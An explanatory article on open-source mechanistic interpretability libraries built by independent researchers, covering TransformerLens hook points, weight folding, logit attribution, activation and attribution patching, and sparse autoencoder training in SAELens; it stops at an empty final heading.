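# Open-source interpretability libraries built by independent researchers

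## What does an interpretability library do, and why did outsiders build their own?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its output. Training produces millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, but no description of the procedure they implement. In an interview with the AI safety podcast host Filan (2023), the researcher Neel Nanda compared the task to recovering a program's source code from its compiled binary.

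An interpretability library is software that loads a model, runs it on a text and lets the researcher inspect or alter the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes between input and output. Three well-known tools of this kind, TransformerLens, SAELens and Neuronpedia, were started by people outside the companies that train the largest models.

### The parts of a language model

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is convenient to study. It has roughly 120 million parameters, very few by today's standards, and it runs on a laptop. Like nearly all current language models, it is a transformer, and much larger models have the same kinds of parts.

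The model first splits a text into pieces called tokens, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer one such as "nappies" takes two. For each token, the model looks up a vector of 768 numbers and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each position that every later part of the model reads from and adds to.

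GPT-2 small has twelve layers, and each layer does two things to the stream. If x stands for the stream at all positions, a layer computes

x′ = x + attention(x), and then x″ = x′ + MLP(x′).

Each part also rescales its input before using it, a step called layer normalisation. Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has twelve attention heads working in parallel, making 144 in the whole model. For every token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights that add up to one, called attention probabilities, and uses them to average those tokens' values. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately, with 3,072 neurons per layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple nonlinear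 function and adds a multiple of its own fixed vector back to the stream.

Because everything goes through the residual stream, parts in distant layers can work together. Nanda illustrates this in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* with induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose "Harry Potter" appears early in a text and "Harry" appears again later. A head in an early layer writes into the stream at "Potter" that the previous token was "Harry". At the second "Harry", a head in a later layer uses that information to attend to "Potter" and raises the probability that "Potter" comes next.

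After the twelfth layer the model converts the final stream vector into logits, one raw score for each of the 50,257 vocabulary entries. The probability of token a is exp(z_a) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over the whole vocabulary, where z is the logit. The denominator is the same for every token, hence

log p_a − log p_b = z_a − z_b.

Researchers like to measure the logit difference between a right answer and a plausible wrong one. The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally, leaving only the effects that favor one answer over the other.

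### Read, change, rerun

GPT-2 small continues the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". A team at Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. In Nanda's summary, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others carry that information to the last position, where it keeps a final group, the name movers, from attending to "John", so they copy "Mary" instead.

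To check such a story, a researcher first reads the attention probabilities of a suspected name mover to see whether the head attends to "Mary". That is only a correlation, so the next step is to intervene. The researcher runs the model up to that head, replaces the head's output with something else, and lets the run continue. If the logit difference collapses, the head mattered.

The usual replacement value is zero, but Nanda warns that later layers may use an activation that always lies between 100 and 102 as a constant, and zeroing it can then wreck the model's performance on every task. An average value is safer but still imperfect, and a value from a different sentence is another option. When a researcher knocks out a name mover, backup heads in later layers take over part of its job, so the damage looks smaller than it should. One experiment is therefore seldom enough. Testing every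 head at every position in the fourteen-token sentence above takes 2,016 reruns, and a careful researcher will want several kinds of replacement and many more sentences. GPT-2 small can do these reruns quickly, but the surrounding code took time to write.

Most open models run on PyTorch, a general toolkit for neural networks, usually through the *transformers* package from Hugging Face, the company that also hosts the model files. PyTorch lets researchers attach a function, called a forward hook, to a module, one of the named building blocks of a model. According to PyTorch's documentation, the hook receives the module's input and output each time the module has run, and any new value it returns replaces the output. Hooks are in principle enough to read and change activations, but there were several nuisances in practice.

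Module names differ from model to model. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025), a paper on a library that handles these differences, gives the example of the list of layers, which is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Meta's LLaMA. An analysis written for one model fails on the other until somebody rewrites it. What a module returns can also change between software versions. From version 4.54 of *transformers*, the layers of Llama and of Alibaba's Qwen models returned a bare array of activations instead of a tuple (a bundle with the array as its first item). According to Dumas, this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Code that takes the first item used to get all the activations, but now gets only those of the first sentence in the batch, with no error message.

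Other quantities are hard to access because a hook captures only a module's inputs and outputs. Hugging Face's GPT-2 code computes the queries, keys and values of all twelve heads in one multiplication, as a single block of 2,304 numbers per token, so anyone who wants the key of head seven has to know which part of the block to extract. Fast attention code may never produce the attention probabilities as a separate result. Dumas has to switch to a slower implementation to expose them, and in late 2025 he still listed access to queries, keys and values as future work.

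Hooks can also stay attached by accident. Attaching one returns a handle, and the hook stays in place until the researcher calls `handle.remove()`. Researchers do much of this work in notebooks, where they can run snippets of code in any order while the model stays loaded. If a snippet that disables a head crashes before it removes the hook, the head stays disabled, and the next experiment measures the altered model with no visible sign of the change.

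### Garcon and the library it inspired

Anthropic's interpretability team had a tool that addressed most of this by the end of 2021. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the tool, which runs a model on a server and lets researchers connect to it from a notebook. The model has "probe points" with names such as `layers.4.mlp.post_activation`. The researcher writes a short function, attaches it to a probe point and sends it with the text to run. The function can save the activation or return an altered one to replace it. It can also do calculations on the server, such as keeping a running list of the ten inputs that activate a neuron most strongly across millions of examples, so most of the data never has to leave the server.

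The team built Garcon because PyTorch hooks in a notebook were manageable for small models but didn't work for Anthropic's largest models, which were spread over several machines. Garcon also proved useful for small models, because the interface was always the same and a server could keep popular models loaded, which reduced what Elhage and colleagues call the "time to first plot". They report using it for "essentially all" of their interpretability work.

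Garcon didn't help people outside Anthropic, because its roughly 1,000 lines of code relied on the company's own infrastructure and model code. The article about it was meant for other laboratories, not for a person working with GPT-2 on a laptop. It offered those laboratories a design to imitate and invited their researchers to get in touch.

Nanda soon became that person. He had worked on Anthropic's interpretability team under Chris Olah and was the second author of the Garcon article. After he left and tried to do research on his own, he "got extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling", as he writes in the creator's note to *TransformerLens*. He found good free software for using and training models, but very little for examining their internals. In 2022 he wrote his own package, EasyTransformer, which he later renamed TransformerLens. He says in the note that he modelled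 its core features on Garcon, and he credits Olah and Nelson Elhage with showing him the value of good infrastructure.

Nanda borrowed Garcon's interface, which has named places in a model where a user can read or replace an activation. He left out the servers because, according to the note, many important open questions need only a small model and a free online notebook. To get around the naming trouble, he wrote a single transformer implementation with built-in hook points and loaded the parameters of many GPT-style models into it, so that a user could move an analysis to another model by changing the model's name. In the first release of *TransformerLens*, Nanda (2022) concedes that this made the code "difficult to read" and recommends that learners start with a cleaner version of GPT-2. He also writes that his main design aim is to keep the gap between having an idea and seeing the result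 as short as possible, an aim that users of Garcon would have recognised.

The creator's complaint seems fair, although the note is his own account of why his library was necessary and doesn't estimate the hours lost. The Garcon article, which predates the library, describes the same default of notebooks and handmade PyTorch hooks for small models, and Dumas was still struggling with the naming problem three years later.

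Two more tools were developed alongside TransformerLens. Joseph Bloom started one of them, SAELens, and Bloom and Chanin (2024) describe themselves as its joint maintainers in *SAELens*. The library trains and loads sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These entries, called features, are often easier to interpret than single neurons.

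Johnny Lin created the website Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 small, and for a while it was a game in which players competed to explain the neurons. Lin (2025) recounts in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that he dropped the game in early 2024 on Bloom's advice and turned the site into a research platform. He released its code in March 2025.

### What "independent" means

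An independent researcher in this field is someone who works without a post at an AI company or a university. Such researchers usually have some funding. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, recommended $70,000 for Nanda's independent interpretability work. Lin paid for Neuronpedia himself at first. He then received a year of support from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that makes grants in AI safety, according to *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*. Bloom trained his first public set of autoencoders during a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers, where Nanda was one of his mentors.

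Independence also doesn't last. When Filan published his interview in February 2023, he introduced Nanda as an independent researcher about to join DeepMind. In *About Me*, Nanda now describes himself as the head of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. The word "independent" therefore fits the start of a project better than its later stages, and it describes a person's employment more than the origin of the ideas. TransformerLens took its interface from Anthropic, and Neuronpedia began with data and code from a team at OpenAI.

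Universities produced the closest alternatives. nnsight comes from David Bau's group at Northeastern University in Boston, and pyvene from Stanford; both teams published their papers in 2024. With pyvene, a researcher specifies which parts of a model to alter, and the library carries out the intervention. nnsight wraps the Hugging Face version of a model without changing its code, whereas TransformerLens, in its original design, replaced that code with Nanda's. Dumas sees drawbacks to both approaches. Rewriting models gives their parts uniform names, but someone has to adapt each new architecture by hand, and the results can differ slightly from the original's. A wrapped model computes exactly what the original does, but users have to work with inconsistent names.

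## How does TransformerLens let a researcher read and change a model?

In its original design, TransformerLens loads a model's published parameters into HookedTransformer, Nanda's own implementation of the transformer. Because he wrote the code himself, he could choose which intermediate values it computes separately. Hugging Face's GPT-2 code packs queries, keys and values into one block, while HookedTransformer uses three matrices and gives the attention heads their own axis. A researcher can therefore find the key of head seven by looking up entry seven on that axis.

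The maintainers now recommend a newer class, TransformerBridge, which wraps Hugging Face's code instead of replacing it. Code written for HookedTransformer still runs, according to the TransformerLens migration guide.

### Hook points

PyTorch can attach hooks only to modules, and many interesting values, such as the sum of two vectors, don't come out of a module. Nanda's solution was to put a tiny module around each of them. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes this module, the HookPoint, as an identity: it returns its input unchanged. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%* (2025), a test report that reprints the library's source code, contains the lines that start the residual stream. Slightly simplified, they are:

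```python
embed = hook_embed(embed_tokens(tokens))
pos_embed = hook_pos_embed(embed_positions(tokens))
residual = embed + pos_embed
```

The two HookPoints have no effect in an ordinary run. If a researcher attaches a function to `hook_embed`, that function receives the token vectors before the addition and can return different ones.

Each HookPoint has a name, and in HookedTransformer the names are the same for every model family. These are some of them for GPT-2 small, with layers counted from zero and n standing for the number of tokens:

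| Hook point | Activation | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| `blocks.5.hook_resid_pre` | residual stream entering layer 5 | n × 768 |
| `blocks.5.attn.hook_q` | queries (keys and values have `hook_k` and `hook_v`) | n × 12 × 64 |
| `blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern` | attention probabilities | 12 × n × n |
| `blocks.5.attn.hook_z` | each head's weighted average of the values | n × 12 × 64 |
| `blocks.5.mlp.hook_post` | neuron activations | n × 3,072 |
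| `ln_final.hook_scale` | the number by which the last normalisation divides | n × 1 |

The full list in the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* has seventeen hook points for the first layer and four outside the layers. The model has twelve identical layers, so it has 208 hook points in total.

Two functions cover most uses. `run_with_cache` runs the model once and returns its logits and a cache, which is a dictionary of activations keyed by name. `run_with_hooks` runs the model with the researcher's own functions attached.

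```python
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2-small")
text = "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to"

# Read: run once and keep the activations
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(text)
pattern = cache["blocks.9.attn.hook_pattern"]

# Change: run again with head 9 of layer 9 switched off
def switch_off(z, hook):
    z[:, :, 9, :] = 0
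    return z

new_logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    text, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.9.attn.hook_z", switch_off)]
)
```

The four axes of `z` are the text's place in the batch, the token position, the head and the position within that head's 64 numbers. In the demo notebook, Nanda zeroes the values of one head in layer 0, which raises the loss (the model's average prediction error) on the first sentence of the GPT-2 paper's abstract from 3.999 to 4.117.

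Caching every activation is convenient for a short sentence but takes a lot of memory for a long text, because the number of attention probabilities grows with the square of the text's length. At GPT-2's maximum of 1,024 tokens, the probabilities for all 144 heads come to about 151 million numbers, or 600 megabytes at the library's default precision. The cache also holds the raw scores used to compute them, which take up the same amount of memory. A researcher can pass `run_with_cache` a filter that keeps only activations with certain names.

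A hook can also save memory by doing its calculation during the run and returning nothing, which leaves the activation unchanged. The demo notebook uses one to find induction heads. It feeds GPT-2 small ten sequences of 50 random tokens, each repeated once. At every token in the second half, an induction head should attend to the token that followed its earlier copy, 49 positions back. The hook stores each head's average attention at that distance. Head 5 of layer 5 scores extremely high. The notebook then repeats the search on DistilGPT-2, a compressed GPT-2 with half as many layers, by changing the model's name.

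The library also helps researchers avoid leaving old hooks attached by mistake. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedRootModule module* describes the typical case, in which a researcher finds a mistake in a hook, attaches the corrected version and doesn't realise that the broken one is still there. `run_with_hooks` therefore removes its hooks at the end of the run. At first, an error inside a hook could stop the function before it removed them. The demo notebook warns about this and recommends calling `reset_hooks()` whenever results look strange. The library now also has a `with model.hooks(...)` block, which removes its hooks on exit, even after an error. Hooks that a researcher adds with `add_hook` still stay until somebody removes them.

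### Rewriting the weights without changing the predictions

By default, `from_pretrained` also rewrites a model's parameters while loading them. The purpose is to remove as much of layer normalisation as possible, since it stands between the residual stream and every part that reads from it. *further comments*, a technical note in the library's repository, gives the derivation. For the stream vector x at one position, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, layer normalisation computes

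x₁ = x − mean(x)

x₂ = x₁ / √mean(x₁²)

x₃ = x₂ ⊙ w + b

where w and b are learned vectors and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A linear layer with matrix W and bias B always comes next. Substituting x₃ into it gives

x₃W + B = (x₂ ⊙ w + b)W + B = x₂(diag(w)W) + (bW + B).

The library can therefore drop w and b, multiply each row of W by the matching entry of w, and add bW to the bias. This is called folding. Suppose x₂ = (1, −1), w = (2, 0.5), W has a single column (3, 4), and there are no biases. The original model scales x₂ to (2, −0.5) and computes 6 − 2 = 4. The folded column is (6, 2), and applying it to the unscaled x₂ also gives 6 − 2 = 4. According to *further comments*, it never makes sense to treat w and W as separate objects, because the model only uses them together.

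Centring the weights that write to the stream makes the subtraction in x₁ unnecessary. Every component that reads the stream first subtracts the stream's mean, so the mean can't affect anything. The library therefore subtracts the average of the entries from each vector that the embeddings, attention layers and MLPs can write. A sum of vectors with mean zero also has mean zero, so x₁ is unchanged. In effect, the model only ever used 767 of the stream's 768 dimensions. The note's author admits to having no idea why discarding one of them should help a model.

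The remaining change to the output concerns the unembedding, the matrix W_U that turns the final stream vector into logits. The library subtracts from each row of W_U the row's average over the vocabulary. At any given position this lowers all 50,257 logits by the same amount c, and the probability of token a becomes

exp(z_a − c) / Σ exp(z_j − c) = exp(−c) exp(z_a) / (exp(−c) Σ exp(z_j)) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_j),

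which is the original probability. The benefit, as TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* explains, is that a component that merely raises every logit no longer looks important.

TransformerLens also moves the value biases of all twelve heads into the layer's shared output bias. A value bias is a learned constant that a head adds to its values. Attention probabilities sum to one, so the constant contributes the same amount wherever the head attends. Moving it keeps researchers from mistaking it for something the head computed.

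Apart from rounding, the rewritten model has the same next-token probabilities, attention probabilities and neuron activations as the original. The residual stream, the heads' values and the logits change, so a residual stream vector from HookedTransformer will differ from the same vector from Hugging Face even though the two models make the same predictions. Setting the processing options to false, or loading with `from_pretrained_no_processing`, keeps the original weights.

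The argument for centring the stream depends on the subtraction in x₁. Llama and many other recent models use RMSNorm, which divides without subtracting the mean, so removing the mean would change their predictions. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* specifies that centring the reading weights and folding biases must both be switched off when folding RMSNorm.

No fixed matrix can reproduce the division in x₂, because doubling x leaves x₂ unchanged, whereas it would double a matrix's output. TransformerLens exposes the divisor at a hook point such as `ln_final.hook_scale`, and the researcher has to decide how to handle it.

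Folding can also reveal structure in a model. GPT-2 has no bias on its output logits, but its last layer normalisation has a learned bias b, which folding turns into bW_U, one constant for each vocabulary entry. In the demo notebook's list of these constants, the comma and " the" are at the top with about 7, and " RandomRedditor" is near the bottom with −3.8. So the model had stored roughly how common each token is in its layer normalisation bias, an unexpected place to find it. The constant is 2.90 for " John" and 1.60 for " Mary", which makes John about 3.7 times as likely as Mary before the sentence has any effect.

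### Direct logit attribution

After the last layer, the residual stream at the final position is a sum of everything that earlier parts wrote there:

x = token embedding + position embedding + Σ (attentionₗ + MLPₗ), with l running from 0 to 11.

Each attention output is itself a sum over twelve heads plus a bias. Once the library has centred the weights, every term has mean zero, and the last normalisation only divides by one number, σ = √mean(x²). If u_a is the column of W_U for token a, b_a its output bias and cᵢ the individual terms of the sum, then

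z_Mary − z_John = Σᵢ cᵢ · (u_Mary − u_John) / σ + (b_Mary − b_John).

Direct logit attribution calculates each component's contribution to the logit difference as a dot product, using activations cached from a single run. In TransformerLens's `ActivationCache` class, `decompose_resid` splits the residual stream by layer, `stack_head_results` splits it by head, and `logit_attrs` computes the dot products using the LayerNorm scale σ from that run.

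The worked example on that page uses an eight-layer model trained on simple children's stories. It is meant to show which of ten components (two embeddings and eight attention outputs) contributes most to producing " road" after the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the". The printed answer, the attention output of layer 3, is wrong. The results form an array of ten components by one text by seven positions, and the code takes the maximum over the whole array, which returns a position in the flattened list of 70 numbers. The code then uses this number, 5, to look up the sixth component, but the sixth number in the flattened list belongs to the token embedding at the sixth position. This is an error in keeping track of indexes, which the same page describes as the biggest source of bugs in this code.

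A related method, the logit lens, shows what the model would predict if it stopped early, by applying the final normalisation and W_U to the stream between layers. On the same prompt, " road" starts 4,442 places below the top-ranked token. It is 78 places below after six layers, 387 after the seventh, and six after the last.

The attribution formula is exact, but it measures only a component's direct contribution to the answer, with σ held fixed. Removing a large component would change σ and rescale all the other contributions. In Redwood Research's circuit for the John and Mary sentence, the early heads that detect the repeated name write nothing that resembles "Mary", so their scores can be close to zero even though the task depends on them. The researcher has to intervene on the model to measure such indirect effects.

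### Activation patching on one sentence

The idea of activation patching is to run the model on two nearly identical texts and move one activation from one run into the other. For the sentence in the code above, suitable texts are:

- clean: "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to"
- corrupted: "When John and Mary went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to"

The right answer is "Mary" for the clean text and "John" for the corrupted one. Both texts have the same names, grammar and length and differ only in one token, the giver's name. The patch can therefore only transfer information that depends on who gave the drink.

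Each name should be a single token, because a patch copies the activation at one position to the same position in the other run. "Claire" is one token in the middle of a sentence but two at the start. By default, the library puts a marker token in front of every text because inactive heads tend to attend to the first position. In the demo notebook, the logit difference for a sentence beginning with "Claire" is 6.754 with the marker and 2.782 without it.

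The measure of success is the logit difference at the last position, LD = z_Mary − z_John. The researcher first runs the clean text and caches its activations, then runs the corrupted text for comparison. In a third run, again on the corrupted text, a hook replaces one activation with its clean value. To do this for head 9 of layer 9, one of the name movers, only one line of `switch_off` has to change: `z[:, :, 9, :] = cache[hook.name][:, :, 9, :]`. The recovered fraction is

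R = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean text and −3 on the corrupted text, and the patch raises the latter to −1.6. Then R = (−1.6 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.2, so this head's output alone closes a fifth of the gap. R is 0 if the patch has no effect, 1 if it fully restores the clean behaviour, and negative if it pushes the model further toward the wrong name. GPT-2's built-in preference for "John" doesn't distort the result, because it adds the same constant to the logit difference in all three runs, and that constant cancels in both subtractions.

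These fractions need not add up to 1, so they aren't shares of responsibility. If two heads only have an effect together, patching either of them alone gives 0. The direction of the patch also changes what is being tested. Putting clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the model can do without it. GPT-2's backup heads can make a name mover head look dispensable in the second test even when it does well in the first.

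The demo notebook applies the method to a small model. Mary is the giver in the clean text, so the right answer is "John". The logit difference is 4.276 on the clean text and −2.738 on the corrupted one. Each run patches the whole residual stream at one position before one layer, so covering all twelve layers and seventeen positions takes 204 runs. Together they show where the relevant information is and roughly when it moves. In the early layers, only the patch at the second "Mary" matters, because nothing else differs yet. Heads in layers 7 and 8 then move the information to the final position, after which patching the second "Mary" no longer helps.

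Patching every head in turn, at all positions together, takes 144 runs, plus the clean and corrupted runs, for a total of 146. To find out at which positions each head affects the output, the researcher has to patch one position at a time. GPT-2 only attends backwards, so the two runs are identical until they reach the giver's name, the tenth of the fourteen tokens in the text. Only the last five positions are therefore worth patching, which takes 144 × 5 = 720 runs. Doing the same for single neurons takes 12 layers × 3,072 neurons × 5 positions = 184,320 runs for one pair of sentences.

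### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate. Let a be the activation of interest in the corrupted run. If its clean value isn't too far away, the logit difference after the patch is approximately

LD_patched ≈ LD_corrupted + (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂LD/∂a,

with the gradient ∂LD/∂a taken in the corrupted run. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, produces this gradient for every activation in a single backward pass. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore yield an estimate for every head, neuron and position at once.

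In the made-up example, suppose the head's output has two numbers instead of 64. The clean value minus the corrupted value is (0.5, −1), and the gradient is (2, −0.4). The estimated effect is 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × (−0.4) = 1.4, which gives a patched logit difference of −1.6 and a recovered fraction of 0.2. The estimate matches the real patch here, and it would always match if the rest of the model were linear.

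Caching gradients in TransformerLens takes a little more work than caching activations. `run_with_cache` can store gradients, but only when the model returns a single number such as its loss, and it doesn't accept a custom measure like the logit difference. To use one, the researcher has to attach the caching hooks separately, compute the measure, run the backward pass and only then remove the hooks. The automatic removal that makes forward hooks safe would delete the backward hooks before they received a gradient.

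The approximation becomes inaccurate when the patch is large and the model's response is nonlinear between the two values, as can happen in attention. For example, if a head divides its attention between two tokens and its score for the first is 7 higher than for the second, it gives the first token a probability of 0.999. If patching in the clean query reverses the scores, that probability falls to 0.001. The gradient of the probability at the starting point is only about 0.0009, so multiplying it by the change of 14 in the score difference gives an estimated drop of 0.013, when the true drop is 0.998.

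Layer normalisation causes a similar problem for patches of the whole residual stream. Doubling a vector doesn't change its normalised version, so the gradient along the vector's own direction is zero. In the extreme case where the clean stream points exactly opposite to the corrupted one, a real patch would reverse the sign of every component's contribution to the logits, but the estimated effect is zero. A single head's output is usually a small part of the stream, so replacing it changes the total much less and the estimate is more reliable.

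The estimate can also be wrong when effects cancel. The gradient sums the effects of all routes from an activation to the output. If one route raises the logit difference about as much as another lowers it, the estimate is near zero, even though the two effects may not cancel when the activation is actually changed by a larger amount.

A sensible procedure is to rank components by the estimate and then patch the highest-ranked ones properly. This exposes components that the estimate overrated, but it misses any component with a saturated attention pattern that was ranked too low to be patched. For a model as small as GPT-2, where 146 runs take little compute, there is therefore little reason to use the approximation on whole heads.

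### What early users did with it

Redwood's study of the John and Mary sentence was an early use of TransformerLens. According to the demo notebook, Arthur Conmy and Alex Variengien wrote the study's code using a version of the library that was still called EasyTransformer.

The first entry in TransformerLens's gallery of research done with the library is *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), by Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues. Grokking is when a small network suddenly improves on unseen examples long after it has memorised its training data. The team trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and examined its weights and activations. They found that it represents each number by sines and cosines at a few frequencies and adds two numbers by combining angles. Removing these frequencies ruined the model's answers, while removing the others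 did no harm. Using measures based on the key frequencies, the team saw the mechanism form gradually, well before the sudden improvement. HookedTransformer suits this kind of work because a user can create a model with random weights and no tokenizer, and feed it numbers directly.

Conmy later automated the patching with Augustine Mavor-Parker and colleagues in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their algorithm, ACDC, treats the model as a graph whose edges connect each component to the later components that use its output. It works backwards from the model's output, one edge at a time, replacing the value passed along each edge with the value from a corrupted text. If the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. The edges that remain at the end form the proposed circuit.

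Patching an edge takes more care than patching a head because the altered value must reach only one downstream component. HookedTransformer has optional hook points for this, `hook_q_input` and its counterparts for keys and values, which give every head its own copy of the incoming residual stream. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete a span of years with an end year later than the start year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had already found by hand. The user chooses ACDC's threshold, and a stricter or looser one gives a different circuit.

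## How does SAELens train and share sparse autoencoders?

Activation patching can show that a neuron affects an output, but the texts that activate the neuron most strongly often cover several unrelated subjects. The usual explanation is superposition, which builds on the linear representation hypothesis. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) summarises this hypothesis as the claim that each concept, or feature, corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, and that these directions are nearly at right angles to one another. In superposition, a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions because their directions overlap slightly.

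Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features to represent. It can represent them with the directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The first neuron has the value 1, −0.5 or −0.5, so it responds to all three features, and its value alone can't distinguish the second from the third. Together, the two neurons identify the feature if only one is present. With more dimensions, more directions can be nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√768 ≈ 0.04, where 0 means a right angle, so thousands of features can share the space if few are active at once.

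### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The purpose of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is to recover such directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector a into a much longer list of feature activations f, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

In the classic version, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the matrices W and the biases b to make this loss small:

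loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. Because the dictionary has more features than the vector has dimensions, many combinations of features could rebuild the same vector. The second term, the L1 penalty, favours combinations that use few features, and λ sets the penalty's strength.

In the example with two neurons, suppose the encoder and decoder use the three directions above, with all biases at zero. If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0) and the encoder computes 2, −1 and −1. ReLU keeps only the 2, and the reconstruction is perfect. If the first two features are both present with strength 1, the encoder computes 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The right features are active but at half their strength, which leaves a squared error of 0.25. Overlap between directions causes little error when few features are active, and more as the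 number of active features grows.

The L1 penalty also shrinks every active feature's activation below its true strength. For a single feature of true strength s and a direction of length one, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest when the activation f equals s − λ/2. With s = 2 and λ = 0.4, f is 1.8. A network could also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving f and doubling the feature's decoder column. To prevent this, SAELens multiplies each feature's penalty by the length of its column.

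### Other ways to keep features sparse

A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty. It keeps the k largest encoder outputs for each token and sets the rest to zero, so every token gets the same number of features regardless of its complexity. BatchTopK holds only the average number of features per token constant. With k = 100 and a batch of 4,096 tokens, it keeps the 409,600 largest values in the whole batch, so one token may use 40 features while another uses 200. If this continued after training, a sentence's features would depend on which other sentences were in the batch. To avoid this, SAELens saves a finished BatchTopK SAE as a JumpReLU SAE, which has a fixed threshold.

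JumpReLU passes a value z through unchanged if it is above a threshold θ and otherwise returns zero. Each feature has its own learned threshold. The penalty depends on the number of active features, called L0, so it is the same for strong and weak features and does not push strong ones to shrink. This count is hard to train on because it changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Google DeepMind's original method substitutes an artificial gradient near the threshold, and SAELens' maintainers recommend at least 2 billion training tokens for it. Anthropic described an easier version with a smooth penalty in January 2025, but published no code or benchmarks with it. According to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, most people ignored it. SAELens now includes both versions.

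The Matryoshka variant addresses a different problem. Suppose one feature stands for animals and another for dogs. Both should be active on a text about a dog, but the SAE can save one active feature by building the animal direction into the dog feature and leaving the animal feature off. Researchers call this feature absorption. Someone who inspects the animal feature would then find that it responds to cats and horses but, for no visible reason, not to dogs. A Matryoshka SAE adds up several reconstruction errors:

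loss = Σₘ ‖a − âₘ‖²

where âₘ uses only the first m features, for instance 4,096, 8,192 and finally all 16,384. The first group has to work without the dog feature, so the animal feature must be active for dogs too. If that group is too narrow, however, it tends to merge concepts that often occur together, a fault known as feature hedging.

In SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the maintainers recommend BatchTopK or JumpReLU for most purposes. They also rate Matryoshka highly, but it takes longer to train and has more settings to tune. They label the L1 and plain TopK versions "legacy", although the L1 version remains the easiest to learn from.

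### A training run

These settings would train a BatchTopK SAE on the residual stream entering layer 8 of GPT-2 small:

```python
from sae_lens import (
    BatchTopKTrainingSAEConfig,
    LanguageModelSAERunnerConfig,
    LanguageModelSAETrainingRunner,
)

cfg = LanguageModelSAERunnerConfig(
    model_name="gpt2-small",
    hook_name="blocks.8.hook_resid_pre",
    dataset_path="apollo-research/Skylion007-openwebtext-tokenizer-gpt2",
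    streaming=True,
    context_size=128,
    training_tokens=300_000_000,
    train_batch_size_tokens=4096,
    sae=BatchTopKTrainingSAEConfig(d_in=768, d_sae=24_576, k=64),
)
sae = LanguageModelSAETrainingRunner(cfg).run()
sae.save_inference_model("layer_8")
```

The hook point has the same name as in TransformerLens, which loads and runs the model. With `streaming=True`, SAELens downloads the text as needed, so training can start immediately. It feeds the text to GPT-2 in pieces of 128 tokens and collects a vector of 768 numbers for each token.

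Neighbouring tokens come from the same document and have correlated activations, which can hurt training. SAELens therefore fills a buffer with activation vectors, shuffles them, uses half of them in training batches, then refills the buffer and shuffles again, so that each batch mixes many documents. At 4,096 vectors per batch, 300 million tokens give about 73,000 training steps.

Storing every activation from this run would take 300 million × 768 × 4 bytes, or about 920 gigabytes. The buffer avoids this, but the model has to process all the text again whenever the researcher tries a different λ or k. Researchers who plan many runs and have the disk space can save the activations once with `CacheActivationsRunner`.

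During training, SAELens can send measurements to Weights & Biases, a service that plots them. These include the number of dead features, which are features that have stopped firing. ReLU's gradient is zero for negative inputs, so a feature that is never active gets no updates and can't recover by itself. A weaker sparsity penalty leaves fewer dead features but encourages dense ones, which fire on more than one token in a hundred or even one in ten. Dense features improve the reconstruction a lot but usually can't be interpreted.

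Researchers also look at L0 and at the explained variance, which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the variance of the activations. A more practical test is to put the reconstructions back into the language model and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. These metrics don't measure whether a person can understand the features, so researchers use dashboards, which are pages that show the texts on which each feature fires.

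SAELens saves an SAE as its weights and a configuration file that records the model and the hook point, and it has a function that uploads the saved SAE to Hugging Face. SAELens' maintainers suggest that beginners copy settings from the configuration file of an SAE they like, and say that a single A100, a data-centre graphics card, can usually train a decent SAE in hours.

### Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small

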